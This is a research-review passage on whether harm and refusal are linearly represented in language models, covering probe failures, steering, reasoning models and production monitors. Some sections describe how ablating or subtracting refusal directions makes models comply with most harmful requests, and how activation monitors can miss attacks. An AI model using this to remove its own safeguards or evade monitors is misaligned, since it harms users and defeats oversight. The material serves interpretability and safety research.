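*ALTSTEER* computes its refusal vector as the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, so harm is present on both sides. Researchers could compare this vector with an over-refusal direction computed from harmless prompts alone, like the one from Joad and colleagues. If the two nearly coincided in the same model, after allowing for sampling noise, true and false refusals would probably share a direction.

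## Why do harm probes fail on new data?

Harm probes separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on data like their training set, but they often misclassify prompts from other sources. Similarly, CAST's condition apparently mistook maths problems for harmful requests. The probes' failures could mean that the model doesn't represent harm linearly, but most of the evidence points to other causes.

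### Why separating the training data proves little

As mentioned earlier, a linear probe can fit any labels if the training set is small enough. To see why, suppose we want it to give each of $n$ training prompts a score of exactly $y_i$, which is $+1$ if the prompt has the label "harmful" and $-1$ otherwise:

$$w^\top h_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n .$$

These are $n$ equations with $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant $b$. If no vector $(h_i,1)$ is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every set of labels. This condition can hold only when $n\le d+1$, and it then holds for any points in general position, meaning with no special alignment. For example, a threshold on a line can correctly classify two different points however we label them, but it can't separate the middle of three points from the outer two.

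Arditi and colleagues used 256 training prompts, and each Llama 3 8B activation has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe trained on these activations would therefore have 4,097 parameters to fit 256 labels, so it could fit them perfectly even if the labels were random.

Having more prompts than dimensions doesn't immediately solve the problem. For points in general position with random labels, the probability that some linear probe separates them is

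$$P=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces this formula to work from the early 1960s and before. In the three-number model, the probability of separation is 1 for four prompts, 0.94 for five, 0.5 for eight and 0.11 for twelve. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.98 for 8,000 prompts and falls to 0.5 at 8,194. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the corresponding rule of thumb that the largest separable set contains, on average, twice as many random examples as there are dimensions. Real activations may have special alignments, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings can then be separated. Training methods also usually penalise large weights, so a real probe may fall short of this limit.

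Testing a probe on unseen prompts rules out pure memorisation, because a probe that had only memorised its training labels would do no better than chance on new prompts. But high accuracy on unseen prompts doesn't show that the probe detects harm. If the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, for example, the probe can score well by using any consistent difference between the two collections.

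### Three causes with different remedies

The probe from the three-number model has weights $(0.6,0.8,0)$ and flags any request that projects above 8.1. In its training data, harmful requests averaged $(7,8,1)$ and harmless ones averaged $(4,4,1)$. The probe could fail on a new dataset for three reasons.

- **The threshold moved.** Suppose every new prompt is longer, which lowers the first number by 3 and the second by 2. The averages become $(4,6,1)$ and $(1,2,1)$, which project to 7.2 and 2.2. The gap is still 5, but the probe no longer flags the average harmful request.
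- **The probe learned the wrong direction.** Suppose the first number tracks harm and the second tracks blunt commands, which happened to be common among the harmful training prompts. If the new harmful requests are polite and the new harmless ones are blunt, the averages are $(7,4,1)$ and $(4,8,1)$. These project to 7.4 and 8.8, so the harmless requests now score higher. No threshold can fix this, but a probe on the first number alone would work.
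- **No linear signal exists.** If the new harmful requests form a ring around the harmless ones, no linear probe can separate them.

Accuracy can be equally poor in all three cases. To distinguish them, researchers can measure the old probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and train another linear probe on old and new data together:

| Cause | Old probe's AUC on new data | AUC of a linear probe trained on both, on unseen prompts |
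|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved | High | High |
| Wrong direction | Low | High |
| No linear signal | Low | Low |

The causes can also occur together, and few studies report both measurements.

### Probes that learned the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failures. Its probes were support vector machines, linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between two groups, trained on the last layer's activation at the last token. The paper tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same sources as the training data.

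For the harder test, they trained each probe on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applied it to three other datasets. The paper reports accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which means the probes classified nearly everything as harmless.

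That pattern could result from a moved threshold, and accuracy on a dataset with only one kind of prompt can't rule this out. Comparing the datasets is more informative. These are the shares of prompts flagged as harmful by some of the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions:

| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
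| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

In six of the seven models, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A moved threshold alone can't explain this, because a probe that still reliably ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. These probes had therefore learned at least partly the wrong direction. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe could do well in training by telling questions from instructions. Training on BeaverTailsEval gave better results, but the probes still flagged only 10 to 31% of HarmBench.

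Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. First, they trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore nearly enough to separate these datasets, although this doesn't prove the probes relied on wording.

In the second control, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in the harmful prompts with innocent ones and kept the grammar, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A harm detector should classify these new versions as harmless, but the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of them. When GPT-4o then rephrased them to remove the typical form of the harmful prompts, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% as harmless. The researchers conclude that the probes relied on instruction patterns. They also found that the probes flagged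 40 to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which are harmless requests that contain alarming words, so individual words also affect the probes.

The substitution experiment has a weakness because the researchers asked GPT-4o for replacements that resemble the original words. In their example, "launder money" becomes "lauder clothes". The activation for such a phrase may still contain some real harm signal because the phrase is so close to the harmful request. Rephrasing may remove that signal along with the instruction pattern. The XSTest result doesn't have this problem, because people wrote those prompts as ordinary harmless requests.

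A nonlinear classifier did little better than linear ones. On Gemma 3 4B, a small neural network with 100 hidden units matched the linear classifiers at 99% accuracy on familiar data. On the prompts with substituted words, all the classifiers were about 23 to 30% accurate. After rephrasing, the neural network reached 90%, compared with 83% for the support vector machine. If the linear boundary had been the main problem, the neural network should have avoided most of the errors. Changing the layer didn't help much either. Accuracy on AdvBench stayed between 23 and 46% for probes from the first, middle or last layer of three models.

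When the researchers asked the models themselves to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless, the models were 96.5 to 100% accurate on two harmless and two harmful datasets, including HarmBench. This shows that the models can compute whether a prompt is harmful, but not that the answer is linearly readable before they are asked.

### Broader training data and polynomial probes

A probe trained on different data can perform very differently on the same benchmark and model. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, a linear probe flagged 99% of 200 HarmBench prompts in Gemma 3 27B, while Wang and colleagues' two probes flagged 0% and 16.5%. The *Beyond Linear Probes* probe was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 prompts, many of them written to mislead safety systems. That probe also used a different layer and averaged the activations of all tokens, so the training data may not account for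 the whole improvement.

The successful probe flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, so it doesn't flag everything. This model therefore has a linear harm signal for HarmBench that the earlier probes missed. This fits the results for Latent Guard, which also detected harm in many reworded requests. But Cao and colleagues' probes missed many harmful requests from new sources, so a probe that works on one dataset may fail on another.

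Some apparent failures come from how the datasets are labelled. The linear probe flagged 33% of the harmless texts in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The researchers found that this dataset and ToxicChat label some sexual or violent requests as harmless, such as requests for bikini wallpapers or a love story in which the girl dies. They consider it reasonable for the probe to flag these requests, and attribute many of the errors to different standards for what counts as harmful. If two datasets label the same request differently, no linear probe can match both labels, whatever its direction or threshold.

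*Beyond Linear Probes* also tests whether curved boundaries help. Its polynomial probe begins with an ordinary linear score for the averaged activation $z$ and adds terms of increasing degree:

$$s=w_0+z^\top w_1+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(z^\top u_{k,r})^k .$$

Each inner term projects the activation onto a learned vector $u_{k,r}$, raises the result to the power $k$ and multiplies it by a weight. Two squared terms, with $u=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$, are enough for the ring example. Unlike Kim's nonlinear map, the polynomial doesn't change the activation.

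The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a probe catches most harmful prompts and most of what it flags is harmful. On the WildGuardMix test set, the full polynomial beat the linear probe in all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points:

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, validation | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
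| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 95.8 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 84.5 |

The validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. Both probes dropped about 10 points or more between validation and test, so a curved decision boundary did little to prevent the drop.

The benefit was larger in some cases. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points on two kinds of harm, requests for private information and social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, the polynomial caught 82.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 78.7% for the linear probe, and its false alarms fell from 12.5% to 8.0%. Moving the linear probe's threshold would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so the polynomial ranked these prompts better. The improvement could reflect some curved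 structure, or several linear signals that matter in different circumstances.

The linear score is also still useful as a first filter. If it gives a confident classification, the system stops, and otherwise it computes the next term. With suitable settings, this was nearly as accurate as the full polynomial and took little more computation than a linear probe.

### When the model changes but the data does not

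The activations a probe receives may also change because developers have replaced the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, both built from the same base. The distilled model had learned from text written by a stronger reasoning model.

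The training prompts came from XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, the set pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompts they had not been trained on.

The difference-in-means direction between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees from the base models to their successors, but the probes' AUC, which started at 0.88 to 0.93, changed by only $-0.011$ to $+0.027$. On prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos never used for training, AUC changed by $-0.015$ to $+0.053$.

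A rotation of this size sounds serious, but simple geometry predicts only a small loss. Let $D$ be the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a $D$ of 1.81. If the groups are equally spread in every direction, rotating the difference between them by 30 degrees multiplies $D$ by $\cos 30^\circ$, or 0.87. That leaves 1.57, which gives an AUC of 0.87.

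The original probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation achieved by new probes trained on the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angle alone. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and therefore didn't affect its scores. Tsatsos also built 38 other directions from unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

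The thresholds transferred less well. At their default thresholds, the base probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%, although their AUC on OR-Bench had barely changed. They still ranked prompts about as well, but more harmless prompts scored above the threshold.

Changing the dataset caused a larger shift. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A new threshold would catch more of them but would still leave errors, because the direction also fitted the new data less well. The base probes' AUC on OR-Bench was only 0.67 to 0.84, and at 0.67 a harmless prompt outscores a toxic one in a third of all pairs.

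Part of the remaining signal may still come from wording. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, close to the Llama probe's 0.67. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some errors may again be in the labels. Tsatsos also ran the chat models without a chat template, so the results may differ in normal use.

### Long inputs and production probes

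*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of failure, in probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code.

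An ordinary linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. Dilution explains why. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 10, and 100,000 tokens of code each score $-1$. The average is

$$\frac{50\cdot 10-100{,}000\cdot 1}{100{,}050}\approx -0.99,$$

almost the same as for the code alone. The direction has detected the request, but averaging has hidden it.

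Using the highest score instead creates the opposite problem. If a prompt contains 10,000 separate passages, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%. Kramár and colleagues saw both problems:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless cybersecurity conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
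| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average. In this study it also passes each activation through a small neural network first, so it isn't linear. The rolling version computes the weighted average separately for each window of ten tokens,

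$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. It then takes the highest window. A short request can no longer disappear among thousands of other tokens, and one unusual token matters less than it would with a plain maximum. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it raised the training cost 22-fold.

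The two linear rows are the most relevant to how harm is represented. Changing only how the probe combined its scores across tokens reduced missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%, so a linear signal was present even in most of the attacks the probe had missed. The probe still raised many false alarms, so its direction was far from precise.

The comparison may make linear probes look worse than they are. On a set of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while logistic regression, also a linear method, had reached 0.94 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes.

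The rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model that reads the prompt. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped. These findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. However, good accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch someone who deliberately manipulates activations to evade it.

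### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Models can often recognise harm when asked, so a probe might work better if it reads the model's activations after such a question. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the real reply.

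The researchers, who work at the security company Zenity, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. They always left the test dataset out of training. The table shows the average change in AUC, in hundredths, compared with a linear probe that used no added text:

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
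| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels helped about as much as the meaningful ones. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify prompts makes the malicious ones easier to separate, whatever criterion it is given. Adding text also improved most probes that combine scores from many tokens.

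In Gemma, the added text seems to help by aligning the difference-in-means vectors from different sources of malicious prompts. Their average cosine was only 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a classification instruction. The instruction also raised the AUC for separating a new source from benign prompts, using a vector computed from the other sources, from 0.74 to about 0.93. But any added text raised the AUC to about this level, so the change may have more to do with where the researchers read the activation than with classification. The explanation also fits Llama poorly, because its AUC was already 0.93 without added text, yet the trained probe improved even more than in Gemma.

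The meaning of the labels mattered much more at a strict threshold. When David and Fomin allowed false alarms on only 1% of benign prompts, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts without added text, 22% with the meaningless labels, and 51% with labels that named the malicious and benign classes.

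## Does the linear picture hold in larger models and in models that reason?

David and Fomin's three models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, which is typical of this literature. Most of the evidence on all four claims comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Much less of it comes from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, or from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks. Coverage also differs between the claims:

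| Claim | Largest open models tested | Reasoning or mixture-of-experts models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable | 70 to 80 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Linearly controllable | 72 to 80 billion | Qwen 3 up to 14B, Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B, OLMoE |
| One-dimensional | 14 billion | Qwen 3 up to 14B |
| Constant across layers and conversations | 27 billion | Six Qwen reasoning models |

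Linear readability of harm-related concepts has been tested on the widest range of models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that linear probes can detect toxicity from early layers even in models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses simple probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes interactions, a related concept.

The claim about dimension has the least evidence from larger models. Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring dimension directly, as the smallest number of directions beyond which adding more barely improves control over the behavior, whether increasing or reducing it. They applied this measure only to models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

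### A model with 80 billion parameters

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, studied Qwen3-Next-80B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model. They wanted it to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China while still refusing harmful requests. The model often avoids the political topics with an official-sounding statement instead of a stock refusal, so they had another model judge its answers and gave each prompt a refusal score from $-1$ to 1.

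Their best steering vectors adjust the difference-in-means $\Delta$ for how much the activations of answered prompts vary:

$$v\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. In the three-number model, if answered requests have variances of 1, 4 and 1 and no correlations, the difference $(3,4,0)$ becomes approximately $(3,1,0)$. The second number counts for less because it also varies a lot among requests that the model answers.

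The refusal score correlated with the projection onto such a vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The correlation peaked at 0.835 in layer 42 of 48, where the projection accounted for about 70% of the variance in the scores. This supports the view that refusal can be read linearly in a much larger model than most studies use. However, the data contrasted political prompts with maths, code and everyday conversation, so a direction that only distinguished Chinese politics from other topics would also correlate well with refusal.

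García-Ferrero and colleagues also infer that refusal is not one-dimensional, because the vector at layer 42 has many sizeable coordinates, and the ten largest account for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This doesn't follow, because a single direction can have many sizeable coordinates or just one, depending on the choice of axes. For example, the direction $(0.6,0.8,0)$ has two, but it becomes $(1,0,0)$ if we turn the axes so that the first one points along it.

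The 1.9% is also about what we would expect from a single random direction. Activations in this model have 2,048 coordinates, and in a random direction with that many coordinates, the ten largest absolute values make up about 1.9% of the sum of all the absolute values. The figure shows that refusal doesn't line up with a few of the model's coordinate axes, but it isn't evidence about how many directions it takes to represent refusal.

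The steering results seem to be better evidence for several dimensions. The weighted version of the researchers' method removed most political refusals from the 80-billion-parameter model and left its refusals of harmful requests intact, but it weakened both in two smaller models:

| Model and method | Political refusals, before and after | Safety refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning, weighted method | 89%, 33% | 99%, 55% |
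| 4B, reasoning, weighted method | 81%, 35% | 98%, 78% |
| 80B, reasoning, weighted method | 92%, 24% | 99%, 99% |
| 80B, reasoning, difference-in-means | 92%, 33% | 99%, 81% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues conjecture that the large model represents the two kinds of refusal separately, while small models condense them into one. The two 4B models differ by 23 points in the safety refusals they kept, and the two methods in the 80B model differ by 18, so other factors matter about as much as size. The difference-in-means vector in the last row also came from a narrower set of prompts.

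Even a single direction could produce the 80B result. Suppose the model refuses whenever a prompt's projection onto that direction exceeds 8, and that political prompts project to 9 and harmful requests to 15. Subtracting 3 would lower these to 6 and 12, so the model would answer the political prompts and still refuse the harmful requests. Comparing the projections of the two kinds of prompt would test this.

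The researchers also steered the 80B model towards refusal. This raised its refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. Pushing for 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too.

### Does routing tokens through experts break the direction?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in each layer with a bank of small networks, called experts. A router gives every expert a weight $p_e$ and uses only the few with the highest weights:

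$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}}p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x).$$

Two tokens in the same request may therefore go through different experts. If each expert represented refusal in its own way, a single direction might not work for all of them. But every expert reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so later layers can still read refusal from that one stream.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) subtracted a difference-in-means vector from the residual stream of GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Without a system prompt, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 94% in GPT-OSS, from 46% to 92% in Mixtral and from 64% to 90% in OLMoE. With system prompts that told the models to be safe, compliance still reached 66 to 94%. Routing between experts therefore doesn't prevent linear control of refusal, at least in these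 models.

They then computed a separate vector from each expert's output. The best single expert they found in any layer recovered 78% of the full vector's effect on average, while the best one in the full vector's own layer recovered 54%. These percentages include the compliance that the models showed before any steering. With that subtracted, the averages are about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the vector from the expert in the full vector's layer did not increase compliance.

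The router's choices were a poor guide to which experts mattered for refusal. Some experts, which earlier work called "safety experts", receive harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones. GPT-OSS was the only model in which vectors from these experts steered refusal better than vectors from randomly chosen experts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the router may pick out experts that detect harm, while other experts produce the refusal. That would fit the evidence for separate harm and refusal directions, but they didn't test this explanation.

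They expect the results to extend to full-size mixture-of-experts models, by analogy with ordinary models. The results on Qwen3-Next-80B give this some support. But it is an odd test of scale because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and its residual stream is half as wide as that of Llama 3 8B. If the room for separate refusal directions depends on this width, as Wollschläger and colleagues suggest, Qwen3-Next-80B has less room than many small models.

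### When the model writes out its reasoning

A reasoning model adds another place where the decision to refuse could be. After each token, the model reads its own text back in, so a sentence such as "this request is dangerous" becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,c).$$

Steering can change which reasoning the model writes, how it answers given that reasoning, or both.

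Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from text written by a larger model. They used 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses, and steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means vector:

| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
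|---|---|---|
| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering, then held fixed | No | 48% |

With its original reasoning in place, the model still refused 61% of the requests even when the researchers steered its activations at every token. The layers before the point of steering still processed text that supported refusal, and later layers could rebuild the refusal signal from it. In the last row, the researchers changed only the text and did not steer the activations, and almost half of the refusals disappeared. The decision to refuse is therefore partly in the reasoning text and not fully contained in any single activation.

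The two effects also seem to reinforce each other. Steering the answer alone reversed 39 refusals, and changing the text alone reversed 48. Doing both reversed 94, more than the 87 that the separate methods would total even if they had no refusals in common. The comparison is approximate because the results varied with the layer steered, and the best layer may differ between conditions.

The 70% is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. But they didn't test removing the reasoning without steering, and a model trained to reason may refuse less when it can't reason. Some of the 70% might be requests that it would have answered without steering.

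Scoring also adds some uncertainty. Phrase matching recognised only 36% of this model's refusals in a hand-labelled sample of 50 replies, so the researchers used a classifier, which was right 86% of the time. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 39% and 94%. The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model, and it is unknown whether larger models show the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal in reasoning models. Their results support this in the sense that the reasoning text also affects refusal, but they aren't evidence of a second direction or curved structure. Changing the activations wasn't enough when the text stayed the same, but once the model could rewrite its reasoning, the same kind of vector reversed 94% of refusals, so linear control worked.

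Winninger's experiments on the Qwen 3 family, whose models can also reason, are weaker evidence that refusal depends on several directions. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised compliance with harmful requests to only 6% in the 14-billion-parameter model. But *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports 91% compliance in the same model after ablating one direction, and adding that direction cut compliance with harmless requests to 1%. The two studies chose their directions and scored replies differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the second result counts for more, because Winninger's direction may just be a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

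### Which trends with size are real?

The best-supported finding is that linear reading and linear control both still work in open models with 70 to 80 billion parameters. The evidence for how they change with model size is much weaker.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, report that steering becomes less effective as models grow. They added refusal vectors to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and measured how much the models changed their choice between a refusal and a harmful answer in multiple-choice questions. With $x$ as the number of parameters in billions, they fitted the largest effect as

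$$y=0.081+2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

This gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost the entire drop is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the curve is nearly flat from there to 70 billion. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three points, so a close fit doesn't show that its shape is right. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector, but they offer this as an analogy with human thought and didn't test it.

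Ali and colleagues' result also conflicts with the near-complete removal of refusal from models with up to 72 billion parameters. The methods differ enough to explain this, since Ali and colleagues steered one layer at a time and scored a choice between two written options. The model family can also matter. Son and colleagues found that adding refusal directions had a strong effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a small one in Gemma, so anyone comparing models from different families could easily mistake a difference in training for a difference in size.

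It is not yet clear whether larger models need more refusal directions. Winninger's results suggest that they do, but the figures for Qwen 3 14B conflict, so the trend has no reliable data point at the largest size. Cones of refusal directions work better in larger Qwen 2.5 models, but finding a cone doesn't show how many refusal mechanisms a model has.

Larger models may be easier to probe. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports that probes on larger models need fewer positive examples, but it tested spam and honesty, not harm. Directions in larger models may also be less stable across conversations. Lampinen and colleagues saw factuality readings reverse much more in Gemma 3 27B than in the 4-billion-parameter version, though nobody has shown the same for harm or refusal.

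### Laboratories' own models, and what a failure would cost

Developers' published work on their own large models is mostly about detecting harm, with little on whether one direction controls refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that linear probes were about as robust as separately trained classifiers against a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probes did worse when they read fewer layers, which suggests that no single layer contains the whole signal, although a weighted sum over all layers is still linear.

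In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining a single layer of the model did slightly better than a classifier that added about 25% to the computation. The retrained layer is nonlinear, but its advantage over the probes doesn't show that harm has a curved representation, because the layer could also have learned features that were hard to read from the original activations.

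In Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues report similar results for known jailbreaks and long attacks. The linear probe missed 70% of the jailbreaks when they averaged its scores, but only 3% when they used the highest running average.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies a much larger model, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter mixture of experts, Beam. Its probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and scores every token. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for one that scored each token on its own, but it also flagged slightly more harmless passages (10.8% against 8.7%). Both probes are nonlinear, so the comparison shows that memory helps but doesn't test whether harm can be read linearly in Beam.

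If harm turned out not to be linearly readable at this scale, monitoring would lose little, because a more flexible classifier can still be small and fast. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters, and running it on a separate processor slowed the model's output by 0.6%. Unfamiliar data is a bigger problem, and a more flexible classifier doesn't solve it by itself. At a strict threshold, the same probe caught 92% of harmful conversations that the researchers generated with an automated attacker, but only 73% of those from real deployment.

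Reasoning matters more for where a monitor is applied. A probe applied only at the end of the prompt measures the model's state before the model has written text that may change its decision. Monitors therefore need to cover the reasoning too, and their training labels need to mark where the harm is. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation instead of one per passage, the probes were slightly better at recognising harmful conversations but far worse at finding the harmful passages within them.

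A failure of linear control would be harder to work around, because a steering vector has to produce the right behaviour as well as detect something. In a reasoning model, developers would at least have to steer while the model generates its reasoning. This is technically possible even in very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes doing it in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, though not for refusal.

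Failed steering could also mislead people who use ablation to check how robust a model's refusals are. Someone who saw only the 6% figure for Qwen 3 14B might conclude that its refusals are hard to remove, even though another direction in the same model removed most of them.
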